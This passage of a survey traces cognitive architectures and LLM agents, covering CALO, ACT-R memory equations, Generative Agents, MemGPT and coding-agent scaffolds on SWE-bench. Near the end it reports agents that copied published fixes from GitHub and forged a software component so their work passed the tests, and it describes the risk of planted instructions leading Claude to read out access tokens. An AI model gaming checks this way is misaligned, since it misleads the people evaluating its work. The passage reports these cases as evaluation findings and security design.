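The project mostly tested PTIME in a controlled setting that simulated a period of real use. Its developers later thought that CALO's evaluation had paid too little attention to whether the technology was useful and easy to use. Some influences on a person's choices are also hard to reproduce in a laboratory. A participant playing a role doesn't have to plan around real commitments, such as collecting her children at four o'clock, so her choices may reveal little about what she would want from a real calendar.

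*Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems* (2016), the developers' full account, describes a tension in testing with real users. The developers needed realistic data to evaluate the assistant, but they did not have a fully working, deployed system that could collect it. Making a research prototype reliable enough for daily work takes a lot of extra development. Yorke-Smith also warns that a test of the whole system can be misleading about one component, and vice versa. For example, if CALO's email module misread an invitation, PTIME could suggest a bad time even though it had learned the user's preferences correctly.

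These are lessons from experience. Yorke-Smith gives no scores to show how much PTIME learned or how much time it saved.

### RADAR's conference crisis

RADAR's developers dealt with part of this problem by comparing their assistant with ordinary software. Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues (2006), in *The RADAR Test Methodology*, asked people to stand in for the planner of an imaginary four-day conference with more than 130 talks and posters. A crisis forced them to rearrange much of the schedule and many of the rooms, then change the catering and equipment orders, update the website and answer emails, while irrelevant messages also arrived. The experimenters partly invented the campus so that people who knew Carnegie Mellon would have no advantage.

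Each participant worked under one of three conditions:

| Condition | What the participant used | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | Outlook, an Excel schedule and a room-booking website | The starting point |
| Radar without learning | The assistant with only the knowledge its programmers had supplied | The benefit of its design and built-in knowledge |
| Radar with learning | The same assistant, plus what it had learned through use | The additional benefit of learning |

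The experimenters defined learning strictly. It counted as learning if Radar identified the capacity of a particular room as important, prompted the user for it and stored the answer, but not if someone copied the specifications of every campus building into the system. Junior team members, most of whom knew little about machine learning, trained Radar before the participants used it.

Both versions of Radar had the same interface and built-in knowledge, so comparing them isolated the effect of learning. The group with ordinary tools made it possible to check whether Radar was also better than those tools, which measuring improvement alone would not show. If learning raised Radar's score from 40 to 55 but people using Outlook and Excel also scored 55, the learning would be real but users would have no reason to switch.

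Steinfeld and colleagues use their version 1.1 results mainly to show what the test could measure and diagnose. They acknowledge that Radar's user interface lagged behind its learning modules, largely because of limitations in Outlook. They had planned a more ambitious comparison for the fourth year, in which a person with Radar would have to outperform a person with ordinary tools and a human assistant.

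### From CALO to Siri

Cheyer and some other members of the project used CALO every day. For wider use, SRI made lighter versions, including CALO Express for people who worked with Microsoft Office. It also developed Active Ontologies, a toolkit for connecting modules and building assistants by dragging and dropping components. An ontology is a formal description of the concepts in a field and how they are related. In an active ontology, the concepts also have processing rules, so the same structure that describes a restaurant booking can be used to interpret a request for one.

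Active Ontologies became the technical foundation of Siri, a company that SRI spun out in 2007. Siri launched its assistant as a free iPhone app, and Apple bought the company in 2010. The following year, Apple built the assistant into the iPhone 4S.

An earlier DARPA project had similarly dropped its more complex parts. The Command Post of the Future, a system for military commanders and their staff, began in the late 1990s. According to Brachman and colleagues, it started with modules for knowledge management, planning, speech and gesture. The developers tried successive versions with military users and dropped speech, gesture and the heavier knowledge-based modules. They kept a shared display in which users could drag items from one another's workspaces, and simple data structures that could hold many kinds of information. Robinson reports that the US Army and Marine Corps used the system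 in Iraq.

Whether CALO succeeded depends partly on what DARPA was paying for. David Gunning, who managed PAL, told Robinson that the programme aimed to create new techniques for "tightly coupled, more powerful systems", not just assemble existing technologies. CALO fell short of that aim. Cheyer mentions daily use of the full system only by people on the project, and the product that reached the public used a much lighter toolkit.

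Brachman and colleagues give more weight to what came out of the programme. Siri is good evidence for their view because it used CALO's technology and grew out of the same institute. Cheyer goes further, saying that today's personal assistants would not exist without DARPA's long support. That is much harder to establish, because companies such as Google and Amazon had their own research programmes and commercial reasons to build voice assistants. Cheyer also co-founded Siri, and Brachman and Gunning had held posts at DARPA, so their accounts are not fully independent.

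A better argument for the large programmes is that some of their results came directly from trying to join the parts, whereas researchers could have improved speech recognition or machine learning in separate projects. Lockheed's team devised the plan and goal graph because its five expert systems had given conflicting advice, and SRI developed Active Ontologies while trying to integrate CALO. Both outlasted the systems they came from. There is much less evidence about the Probabilistic Consistency Engine, which neither SRI nor Brachman and colleagues mention among the parts that went into Siri.

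## Long-term memory in ACT-R and in LLM agents

DARPA wanted CALO to keep learning about its user for as long as she used it. An assistant that does this soon stores far more memories than it can consider in one decision, so it must choose which ones to retrieve. ACT-R, the architecture most focused on modelling human psychology, makes this choice with an equation that psychologists have tested against human memory. LLM agents have to make the same choice because their context windows are limited, and most use a simpler method.

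### One item per buffer

*An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes ACT-R as a set of modules around a central production system. A visual module identifies objects, a manual module controls the hands, a goal module tracks current intentions, and a declarative module retrieves facts and past events. Each module does a lot of work in parallel but shares results only through a buffer that holds a single item. This item is called a chunk, but it is unrelated to the rules that Soar learns by chunking.

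The production rules can read only the buffers, and only one rule fires in each cycle of about 50 milliseconds. (Soar fires every rule that matches.) When several rules match, ACT-R picks the one with the highest utility. A rule's utility is its estimated chance of leading to the goal times the value of the goal, minus the expected cost. Random noise makes the choice vary.

The goal buffer matters because the same input can call for different actions. A person who sees the numbers 64 and 36 might add them, subtract them or dial them on a phone. If the coat assistant ran on ACT-R, its goal buffer would hold the question about the coat. A rule would then request a memory of a similar outing from the declarative module, which would search all its memories at once and return one for the next rule to use.

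These limits are claims about people. In one experiment described by Anderson and colleagues, participants named the pitch of a tone aloud while pressing a key to show where something appeared on a screen. The key press took 283 milliseconds, compared with 279 when done alone, and naming the tone took 456, compared with 445. ACT-R reproduces this small slowdown because the two tasks need the central production system at slightly different moments. Other psychologists took similar results as evidence against a central bottleneck, so the question was still in dispute. An engineer has no particular reason to copy the limit, since an LLM can take in many memories in a single prompt.

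### An equation for what to remember

Every past use of a memory adds to its base-level activation, and each contribution shrinks as time passes:

B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d)

Here each t is the time since one use, and d is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. With that value, a use contributes one divided by the square root of its age. Suppose the assistant used a memory 1, 4 and 100 hours ago. The contributions are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so B is ln(1.6), or 0.47. A memory that it used only once, 100 hours ago, has a B of ln(0.1), or −2.30. (Measuring time in minutes would lower both by the same amount, so only the differences matter.)

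The current context can raise a memory's activation. Each cue in the current goal adds its weight times the strength of its link to the memory. The weights are equal and sum to 1. The strength of a link is a constant, often about 2, minus the logarithm of the number of memories that share the cue, so a cue linked to many memories raises the activation of each one less.

If the cues are "walk", which three memories share, and "cold", which belongs to only one, the boost is 0.5 × (2 − ln 3) + 0.5 × 2, or 1.45. ACT-R then compares the total with a retrieval threshold. Because activation is noisy, a memory just below the threshold still has some chance of being retrieved. The table uses an invented threshold of −1 and a typical amount of noise.

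| Past uses | Matching cues | Base level | Boost | Activation | Chance of retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 100 hours ago | None | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 98% |
| 100 hours ago | None | −2.30 | 0 | −2.30 | 4% |
| 100 hours ago | "walk" and "cold" | −2.30 | 1.45 | −0.85 | 59% |

So ACT-R can forget something without deleting it. The memory of the old walk is almost impossible to retrieve until somebody mentions being cold on a walk. Activation also determines how quickly a memory is retrieved. A memory right at the threshold takes about 0.35 seconds, and more active ones take less.

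### How well the equation fits people

Anderson and colleagues tested these equations on an earlier experiment in which people practised for ten days recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". Some people and places appeared in only one sentence, and others in three. The model predicts that retrieval takes about twice as long when both the person and the place appear in three sentences, and that a little over four times as much practice makes up for this. Participants were slower on those sentences and faster with practice, and the predicted and observed times correlated at 0.986. The researchers fitted two numbers to convert activation into milliseconds, but the correlation does not depend on either.

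The form of the equation came from an earlier study of when people need information. In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, Anderson and Schooler (1991) argued that a good memory system should make an item available in proportion to the odds that someone will need it now. To estimate those odds, they counted words in two years of *New York Times* headlines, words that adults said to children, and the senders of Anderson's email. A word that had appeared in headlines on 20 of the previous 100 days had about a 20 percent chance of appearing the next day. The odds also fell as a power function of the time since an item last appeared, with exponents of −0.73 for headlines, −0.77 for speech and −0.83 for email.

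Human forgetting has the same general form. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how much effort he saved when he relearned lists of nonsense syllables after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. A power function fits his results well, but an exponential function does not. Exponential decay removes the same fraction of what remains every hour, while under a power function that fraction shrinks over time. The curve Anderson and Schooler fitted to his data falls by only about a third between day 1 and day 31.

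The standard equation misses the well-known spacing effect, in which people who will be tested much later remember more if they spread out their practice. With a fixed d, moving the first of two practice sessions further into the past can only lower activation, so the equation always predicts better memory when the sessions are close together. Anderson and Schooler had proposed a more complicated version in which the effect of a session decays faster if it closely follows another. They also acknowledged that the match between memory and the environment could be a coincidence, although they thought the environment had shaped memory.

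### Generative Agents

LLM agents got a retrieval formula of their own in *Generative Agents* (2023), which simulated a village of 25 characters using the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. Each character has a memory stream, a list of everything it has perceived, written in plain sentences with the time of creation and the time of last retrieval. Summarising the whole list produced bland answers, so the scaffold scores every memory and puts the highest-scoring ones that fit into the prompt:

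score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the memory was last retrieved. The LLM rates each new memory's importance from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Relevance is the similarity between the memory and the current situation. To compute it, the scaffold converts both texts into lists of numbers called embeddings and compares them. The scaffold then rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest value among the memories is 0 and the highest is 1. The formula allows a different weight for each score, but the experimenters set them all to 1.

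Suppose the coat assistant used this formula and held only three memories (the similarity and importance figures are invented):

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled scores, in the order of the formula | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She came back cold from a walk | 168 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 + 0.38 + 1 | 1.38 |
| She got into medical school | 72 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.48 + 1 + 0.17 | 1.64 |
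| She had toast for breakfast | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1.00 |

The formula ranks the memory of medical school first for a question about a coat. This does little harm if the prompt has room for several memories, because the cold walk is included too, but it shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. ACT-R counts every past use of a memory, while this formula considers only the latest. Old memories also fade more slowly in ACT-R. A single use loses about two-thirds of its contribution between 100 and 1,000 hours later, whereas the recency score in this formula falls by 99 percent before rescaling.

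The characters also form reflections, which are more general conclusions about what they have seen. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the scaffold takes these steps:

1. It gives the LLM the 100 latest records and asks for three questions they could answer, such as what Klaus Mueller is passionate about.
2. It retrieves memories relevant to each question, including earlier reflections.
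3. It asks the LLM for insights and the records that support them.
4. It stores each insight in the memory stream, with pointers to that evidence.

Klaus was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with. When he had only observations, he chose his neighbour Wolfgang because they saw each other most often. When he also had reflections, he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

The experimenters tested the design by interviewing the characters after two days of game time. A hundred people ranked the answers by believability, and the experimenters converted the ranks into scores with a rating system like the one used for chess players.

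| Version | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| Without reflections | 26.88 |
| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Answers written by human crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| Without observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory. The test supports having a memory and adding reflections to it, but not the specific retrieval formula, because every version with access to memories used the same one. A believable answer can also be false. Some characters embellished what they remembered. Another, Tom, was not sure there was a Valentine's Day party but recalled that he planned to discuss an election at it.

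### What an episodic memory would add

Researchers often cite Generative Agents as an example of episodic memory in an LLM agent, although its developers did not call it that. *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2025) compares it with a list of properties that earlier work on Soar had drawn from human episodic memory. Generative Agents has several of these properties. Its memories are about the agent's own life, its reflections can cover periods of any length, and retrieval happens spontaneously.

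The Generative Agents architecture has no way to divide experience into episodes, as Wray and colleagues point out. In the original paper, an agent reflects when the total of the importance ratings passes a threshold, and the LLM then reads 100 records. Wray and colleagues mistakenly say that every 100 observations trigger a reflection, but their point still holds because neither trigger marks where one event ended and another began.

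The scaffold also gives the characters no way to search their memories deliberately. Tom had already retrieved a plan that mentioned a party, so a second search for "party" might have settled whether there was one.

Wray and colleagues give Generative Agents only partial credit for encoding specificity, the principle that people store an event's context and remember the event more easily when that context returns. Walking into a childhood home can bring back things that happened there, even if they are unrelated to the reason for the visit. Generative Agents records some of the objects present, but it searches its memories by similarity of meaning. A question about a coat would retrieve a memory about being cold more readily than one about losing an umbrella at the same windy corner.

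The comparison is a checklist that does not measure how much an agent would gain from any of the missing properties. Wray and colleagues present those properties as questions for experiments.

### Paging between a window and a store

Deliberate search is the main idea of MemGPT, which lets an LLM manage its own context window. Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, borrowed the design from computer operating systems, which move data between a small fast memory and a large slow disk so that programs seem to have more memory than the machine does. MemGPT divides the prompt into three parts:

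- System instructions, which the model can read but not change.
- Working context, a block of fixed size where the model can write key facts.
- A queue of recent messages and tool results, which begins with a summary of older ones.

One database outside the context window keeps every past message, and another holds documents and longer notes. The model searches both with tool calls. When the prompt reaches, for example, 70 percent of the window, the scaffold adds a warning so that the model can save what it needs. When the window is full, the scaffold removes a block of old messages and writes a new summary from the old summary and those messages. The removed messages stay in the first database.

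In the main test, the model had to answer a question about something from five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 got 32.1 percent right on its own and 92.5 percent with MemGPT. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved less, from 38.7 to 66.9 percent, so the benefit also depended on how well the model could use the search tools.

But the models without MemGPT saw only a summary of the five sessions. Each session had about a dozen messages, and Packer and colleagues estimate that a typical message is 50 tokens (word fragments), so all five sessions came to roughly 3,000 tokens. GPT-4 could take in 8,192, so the full text would probably have fitted. The experiment is good evidence that searching the original messages works better than using a summary, but it does not compare search with giving the model the whole conversation.

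### How compaction can lose an instruction

MemGPT's summary is a form of context compaction, and it can leave out an instruction. For example, a user might ask an agent to tidy her inbox but not to delete anything until she has approved it. Her message goes into the queue, and after the agent has read several hundred emails, MemGPT warns it that the context window is filling up. The condition stays in the window if the model copies it into the working context, but if the model saves only a list of newsletters, the condition is removed along with the oldest messages. The agent may then continue with a summary such as "The user wants her inbox tidied, and there are 140 newsletters so far," which is accurate but omits the condition.

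Her original message is still in the database, but the model has no obvious reason to look for it. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this "memory blindness" and notes that it is hard to diagnose. A failed call to another program returns an error message, but removing the wrong record only makes the next response worse, which here could mean several hundred deletions.

Repeated compaction adds to the risk because each summary builds on the previous one. If every round had a 90 percent chance of preserving the condition, the chance of it surviving ten rounds would be only about 35 percent.

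ACT-R's equation would not solve this. An instruction the user gave once, 100 hours ago, has a base level of −2.30, like any other memory with that history. Past use is a reasonable guide to which facts someone will need, but a prohibition may matter only once, weeks after the user stated it, and the agent must then recall it without a reminder. It is safer to store standing instructions outside the text that the scaffold summarises, and to copy them into every prompt. MemGPT has two suitable places for them, the system instructions and the working context, although the model decides what goes into the working context. The model may still disregard an instruction in its prompt, which is a reason to have permission checks outside the model as well.

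### Tests of activation and forgetting

Plain similarity search is still the main way agents retrieve memories, according to the survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025). Danig (2026), in *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems*, argues that similarity search fails on questions about causes. If someone asks why a company cancelled a project, the search will find the announcement. But the cause may be a lost customer, which led to a lower forecast and then a smaller budget, and the record of that loss may not resemble the question. Danig's design adapts ACT-R's activation equation and follows links from one record to the next, taking new cues from each record it retrieves.

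The adaptation is loose because it replaces the sum over past uses with a count of successful uses and a single elapsed time. It may therefore not distinguish three uses in one afternoon from three spread over a month. Danig reports no measurements and offers the design as a hypothesis to test. Danig also lists a risk that applies to ACT-R and Generative Agents. If retrieving a memory makes it easier to retrieve again, a frequently cited status report can keep outranking the one customer email that explains what happened. To address this, Danig would strengthen a memory only after it has proved useful.

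Some of the components have been tested separately. *HeLa-Mem* (2026) links memories by association and, like ACT-R, lets activation spread along the links, but it does not use ACT-R's equation. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, its score fell from 34.74 to 32.19 percent without spreading activation. It fell further, to 29.87 percent, without the component that reflects on stored memories. This agrees with Generative Agents, where reflections made a larger difference than plans.

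The evidence for forgetting is weaker. Removing it from HeLa-Mem had little effect, which its developers attribute to the conversations being only about 300 turns long. *FadeMem* (2026) reports 45 percent less storage and better retrieval, but its system also merges related memories and resolves conflicts between them. In *LiCoMemory* (2025), accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers set the decay too high, because the system prioritized recent but irrelevant memories.

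A small experiment in *CAMeR* (Lai, 2026) suggests how easily a decay formula can go wrong. Lai ran several formulas over 100 rounds of queries. Two that depended on elapsed time drove nearly all the memories' weights toward zero, and memories that no query had matched ended up with higher weights than those that queries had used. Lai blames exponential decay, but the CAMeR formula multiplies weights by 0.99 each round, which is also exponential. The failure may have come from how the test applied the other formulas. CAMeR's own results are also hard to rely on, because in its worked example two memories that it supposedly rejects score 0.31 and 0.35, above the stated threshold of 0.25.

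### Retrieval, longer contexts and retraining

As context windows grow, an agent can sometimes skip retrieval and read its whole history. Lai's system used 83 percent fewer tokens than reading the whole history would have, which lowers cost but doesn't show whether the answers were as good. *Human-Like Lifelong Memory* cites evidence that a longer context alone can, in the worst case, degrade reasoning by 85 percent, even when the model has found the right information. Retrieval can also fail. The survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) points out that retrieving too few memories makes an agent forgetful and inconsistent, while retrieving too many brings back the noise and cost that retrieval was supposed to avoid.

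A fair test would give the same model the full history, a summary and a set of retrieved memories, then compare the answers and the number of tokens used. Danig's proposed evaluation includes six alternatives, one of which is notes that an LLM periodically rewrites, but it omits the full history. Danig cites an internal evaluation at Anthropic in which adding such notes to search raised the score from 53 to 61 percent and used fewer tokens.

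An agent can also store memories by training them into the model's weights. *Route to Remember* (2026) found that one such system answered 59.9 percent of questions correctly about the newest material and 39.0 percent about older material. False answers rose from 33.0 to 49.8 percent, so the system mostly replaced the lost correct answers with false ones instead of declining to answer. A system that retrieved memories from a separate store was about as accurate on older material as on new, and slightly more accurate overall, at 46.1 percent compared with 43.7. The trained system did clearly better on questions where memories conflicted.

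### Boundaries between kinds of memory

Soar and ACT-R keep facts and rules in separate stores with different operations. A fact in ACT-R can be retrieved when its activation is high enough, but it can't fire like a production rule. Generative Agents instead stores observations, plans and reflections as sentences in one list, and the LLM determines how each one is used.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, argues that LLM agents have inherited the older architectures' names for kinds of memory without the mechanisms that kept those kinds separate. A lesson about how to do a task can overwrite a fact, an expired permission can still lead to a tool call, and a record the user deleted can survive in a summary. The surveyed works cover storing and retrieving information much more than correcting or removing it.

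For example, the coat assistant might reflect on one cold walk and store the sentence "The user always needs a coat." Later it could treat this sentence as something the user said, or follow it as an instruction. If the user deletes the record of the walk, the sentence remains. Generative Agents stores pointers from each reflection to its evidence. With such pointers, a scaffold could find the sentence and delete it too, but only if someone has written code to do so.

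The older architectures and LLM agents differ less sharply than Ding and colleagues suggest. In MemGPT, ordinary code enforces a real boundary by keeping the system instructions read-only. The separate stores in Soar and ACT-R did not make their contents true, and dividing memory into facts and rules doesn't specify whose permission an agent needs or when that permission expires. Ding and colleagues propose recording such information for every item an agent keeps, including where it came from, who may use it, whether it can authorise an action, and how to undo its effects. For the sentence about the coat, the record would show that the assistant inferred it from a single walk and that the user never said it.

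## LLM coding agents and the software around the model

Scaffolds do several jobs for a model besides handling memory. Coding agents are useful for studying these other jobs because a program's tests measure success fairly objectively, and researchers can change either the scaffold or the model while keeping the other fixed. The older projects rarely allowed such comparisons. Hearsay-II and HARPY had the same task but used different rules for the sounds of speech, and TacAir-Soar had no counterpart in another architecture.

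### A bug fix, step by step

Suppose the coat assistant reads Fahrenheit temperatures as Celsius, so it advises against a coat when it is 59°F (15°C) outside. Its developer gives the problem to a coding agent. The project and its messages are invented, but the tools and checks come from a scaffold that Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*.

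1. The scaffold builds a prompt from its general instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the developer's message: "The assistant says no coat is needed at 15 degrees. Please fix this."
2. The model generates a sentence about finding the code that reads the temperature, and a request to search the project for "temperature". The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the prompt: `weather.py, line 12: return data["temperature"]`.
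3. The model requests the whole file, and the scaffold returns it with line numbers. A comment on line 11 mentions that the weather service reports Fahrenheit.
4. The model writes a short plan: convert the temperature, run the tests, report back. The scaffold stores the plan and adds it to every later prompt.
5. The model requests an edit that changes line 12 to `return data["temperature"] - 32 * 5 / 9`. The scaffold checks that the file is inside the project, that the model has already read it and that the agent may change it. It then makes the edit and runs a quick check for syntax errors and undefined names, which finds nothing.
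6. The model requests a test run. The scaffold runs the tests and returns their output, which includes `expected 15, got 41.2`.
7. Python multiplies before it subtracts, so the formula needs brackets. The model requests a second edit, to `return (data["temperature"] - 32) * 5 / 9`, and another test run. This time all the tests pass.
8. The model generates a message to the developer instead of a tool call, and the scaffold ends the loop.

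In this example, the model chose what to search for, what to change and whether to run the tests. The scaffold determined which tools the model could request, how much of each result went into the prompt and which edits the model could make. The model normally ends a run, but Fan and colleagues' scaffold also ends it after 300 steps or after the same call has failed eight times in a row.

The scaffold would still have accepted the final message if the model had never run the tests. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that agents had roughly twice the odds of solving a task if they tested after their last edit. Part of the difference may arise because runs that are going well are more likely to reach testing, although the comparison accounted for run length.

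### From ReAct to a hundred lines of Python

The basic loop goes back to ReAct, a method from 2022 in which the model writes a thought, takes an action and reads the result before writing the next thought. Wray and colleagues point out that ReAct, unlike many older architectures, has no step for making a commitment, and ask whether adding one would improve it.

Fan and colleagues provide part of an answer. They ran their scaffold's ReAct loop with and without the stored plan from step 4 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects on GitHub. The smallest of their four models solved 25.2 percent with the plan and 13.6 percent without it. The two best models' solve rates were 2.0 and 0.4 percentage points lower with the plan, but they cost about 30 percent less to run, mainly because they did less checking after their edits. A stored plan is a weak form of commitment,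 though, since the model can rewrite it at any time and the scaffold has no procedure for deciding whether to keep it.

In spring 2023, the open-source programs AutoGPT and BabyAGI applied a similar loop to almost any goal. A user entered a broad goal, such as growing a business, and the program had the model invent tasks, work on them and add new ones to the list. Both programs attracted a lot of attention, but their runs often went in circles or drifted into side tasks. The models of the time made frequent mistakes and had small context windows, and a goal like growing a business has no test to show whether the last step worked.

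Fan and colleagues found that a small context window alone can greatly lower an agent's success rate, even with newer models. When they limited the window to 32,000 tokens and did not shorten the history, about 79 percent of runs on SWE-bench Verified ended because the window overflowed. Shortening the history at that size raised the success rate by an average of 36 percentage points. With a window of 128,000 tokens, the gain was under 3 points.

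SWE-agent, from 2024, had the much narrower job of repairing software. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues gave the model commands made for that job, including a file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time and an editor that rejected changes with syntax errors. They reported that GPT-4 Turbo solved 18 percent of a 300-task set with these commands and 11 percent with an ordinary Linux command line.

At that stage, letting an agent choose its next step did not always help. Agentless took every bug through the same sequence of locating the fault, writing a repair and validating it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists published scores with GPT-4o of 38.8 percent for Agentless and 23.2 percent for SWE-agent. Hearsay-II's designers had also run its early stages in a fixed order, after finding that the ratings there were too unreliable to guide a search.

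Better models reduced the need for special commands. SWE-agent's developers later released mini-SWE-agent, roughly 100 lines of Python that give the model only a command line. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified. The full SWE-agent led by 9.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 4.1 points with Claude 4 Sonnet. With Claude Opus 4.5, the survey lists mini-SWE-agent at 76.8 percent and OpenHands, a far larger scaffold, at 77.6 percent.

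### Same model, different scaffold

On that leaderboard, the choice of scaffold seems to matter almost as much as the choice of model. Hu and colleagues found a gap of 19.4 points between the best and worst scaffolds with the same model, and one of 22.8 points between Claude models with the same scaffold. But leaderboard entries come from different teams working under different conditions, so the gaps are hard to interpret.

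Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, identify two problems that affect even the more careful comparisons. First, an unchanged agent's score on SWE-bench Verified can vary by up to 6 points across ten runs. Second, a score can depend on how well someone connected the scaffold to the benchmark. In a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, the same scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 percent with a full one.

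Liu and Han therefore compared the effect of changing the scaffold with the variation between repeated runs. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks, but so did running the same agent again. Changing the model changed 26 percent. They also looked for tasks where one scaffold reliably beat another. With two of the models, they found 12 cases where only one of two scaffolds solved the task in each of two rounds of testing. The same scaffold succeeded both times in only five of those cases.

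A single run would have been misleading in one comparison. On 445 other tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode. This difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared when Liu and Han combined the two runs.

The table compares their results on the hardest tasks with those of three other experiments from 2026. Each range gives the smallest and largest gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst results.

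| Study and benchmark | Models and scaffolds | Main limit | Gap between scaffolds, same model | Gap between models, same scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han: SWE-bench Verified, 45 hardest tasks | Seven models; Claude Code, OpenCode, mini-SWE-agent | Same cap on steps; time limits varied | 4–14 | 51–60 |
| Dan and colleagues: SWE-Bench Pro V2, 642 tasks | GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, Inkling; mini-SWE-agent, Pi, OpenCode | 50 minutes per task | 0.9–7.5 | 6–13 |
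| Fan and colleagues: SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | Four models; one scaffold, with a full set of tools or only a command line | 300 steps | 2–23 | 43–59 |
| Hu and colleagues: ProgramBench, 200 tasks | Qwen3.7-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro; mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode, Claude Code and the researchers' own NanoHarness | 300 steps | 8–9 | 0.4–2.3 |

These figures do not show how much the model matters relative to the scaffold in general, because the gap between models depends on which ones the researchers picked. Liu and Han's models ranged from a small one that anyone can download to Claude Opus 5.5, so a large gap was to be expected, while Hu and colleagues' last comparison used two models of similar strength.

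Dan and colleagues calculated that the task explained 32 percent of the variation in success, the model 2.7 percent and the scaffold 0.3 percent. Most of the rest was variation from one attempt to the next. Even the model's share is small because the agents solved between 84 and 98 percent of the tasks, so their success rates had little room to differ.

The choice of scaffold does have a large effect with some models. On the 445 tasks, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B. A likely reason is that this model often exceeded the length limit for a single response. Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. A developer who had tested only one of these models would have drawn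 the wrong conclusion about how OpenCode performs with the other.

The scaffold can affect cost more than success. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call to the model, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But a small scaffold is not always cheaper. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent needed 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and it used the most tokens of the three scaffolds because it sent the growing history again at each step.

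### What has moved into training

ReAct needed a prompt to get a model to write out its reasoning before acting. Developers now train models to reason this way, so the scaffold no longer needs that prompt. Training has also replaced some of the scaffolding that kept long tasks on course. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached what it treated as the end of its context window, so they changed the scaffold to clear the window and resume from written notes. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight" with that model.

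Training can also make a model dependent on one kind of scaffold. When Fan and colleagues removed the smallest model's file and search tools, leaving only a command line, the model kept trying to call the missing tools. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 66 percent of its runs ended after such calls. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one scaffold scored as much as 29 points lower in another.

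A scaffold can even lower the performance of a model trained to use it. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained for SWE-agent, on writing individual functions. The model scored 66.6 without a scaffold, 39.6 with a scaffold limited to ten steps, and 63.5 with a limit of 75 steps.

Claude had at most a small advantage in Claude Code in Liu and Han's tests, although the same company makes both. In three runs with Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hardest tasks. It solved 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On the easier tasks, it scored about 2 points higher with Claude Code, but the difference was not statistically significant after Liu and Han corrected for the number of comparisons.

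Other functions remain outside the model because better training cannot replace them. A model only generates text, so another program has to run the code it writes. It also keeps nothing between calls unless another program stores it. Anthropic's hosted service for agents writes every event to a log that is separate from both the scaffold and the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's code runs. If the scaffold crashes, a new copy reads the log and continues from the last event. If the sandbox fails, the model gets an error message and can request a new sandbox.

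Anthropic originally kept passwords and access tokens in the same sandbox as the code Claude generated, so an attacker who planted instructions in a file or web page could have tried to get Claude to read them out. The engineers moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. They had considered giving each token fewer powers, but this would have relied on an assumption about what Claude could not do with a limited token, and that assumption becomes less safe as models improve.

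Checks on the finished work need similar protection. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed internet access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71 percent of attempts. Dan and colleagues cut off the internet and found that some agents forged a software component they could not download. The forgeries passed the tests in the agent's sandbox but failed when the researchers applied the agent's changes to a clean copy of the project.

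### Tasks that last for hours

A bug fix may fit in one context window, but building a whole application usually does not. For such tasks, Anthropic's engineers published a design in November 2025 that keeps the state of the project in files. AI Engineer (2026), in a write-up of a talk by Anthropic staff, describes how the first agent turns a request, such as building a copy of the messaging program Slack, into:

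- a list of features, each marked to show whether it passes its tests
- a progress file
- a Git repository, which records every version of the code
- a script that sets up the project.

A coding agent then implements one feature at a time. After each session, the scaffold clears the context and starts a new agent, which continues the work from the files. Unlike compaction, this carries over no summary of the old conversation, so anything the last agent did not write down is lost unless it is visible in the code.

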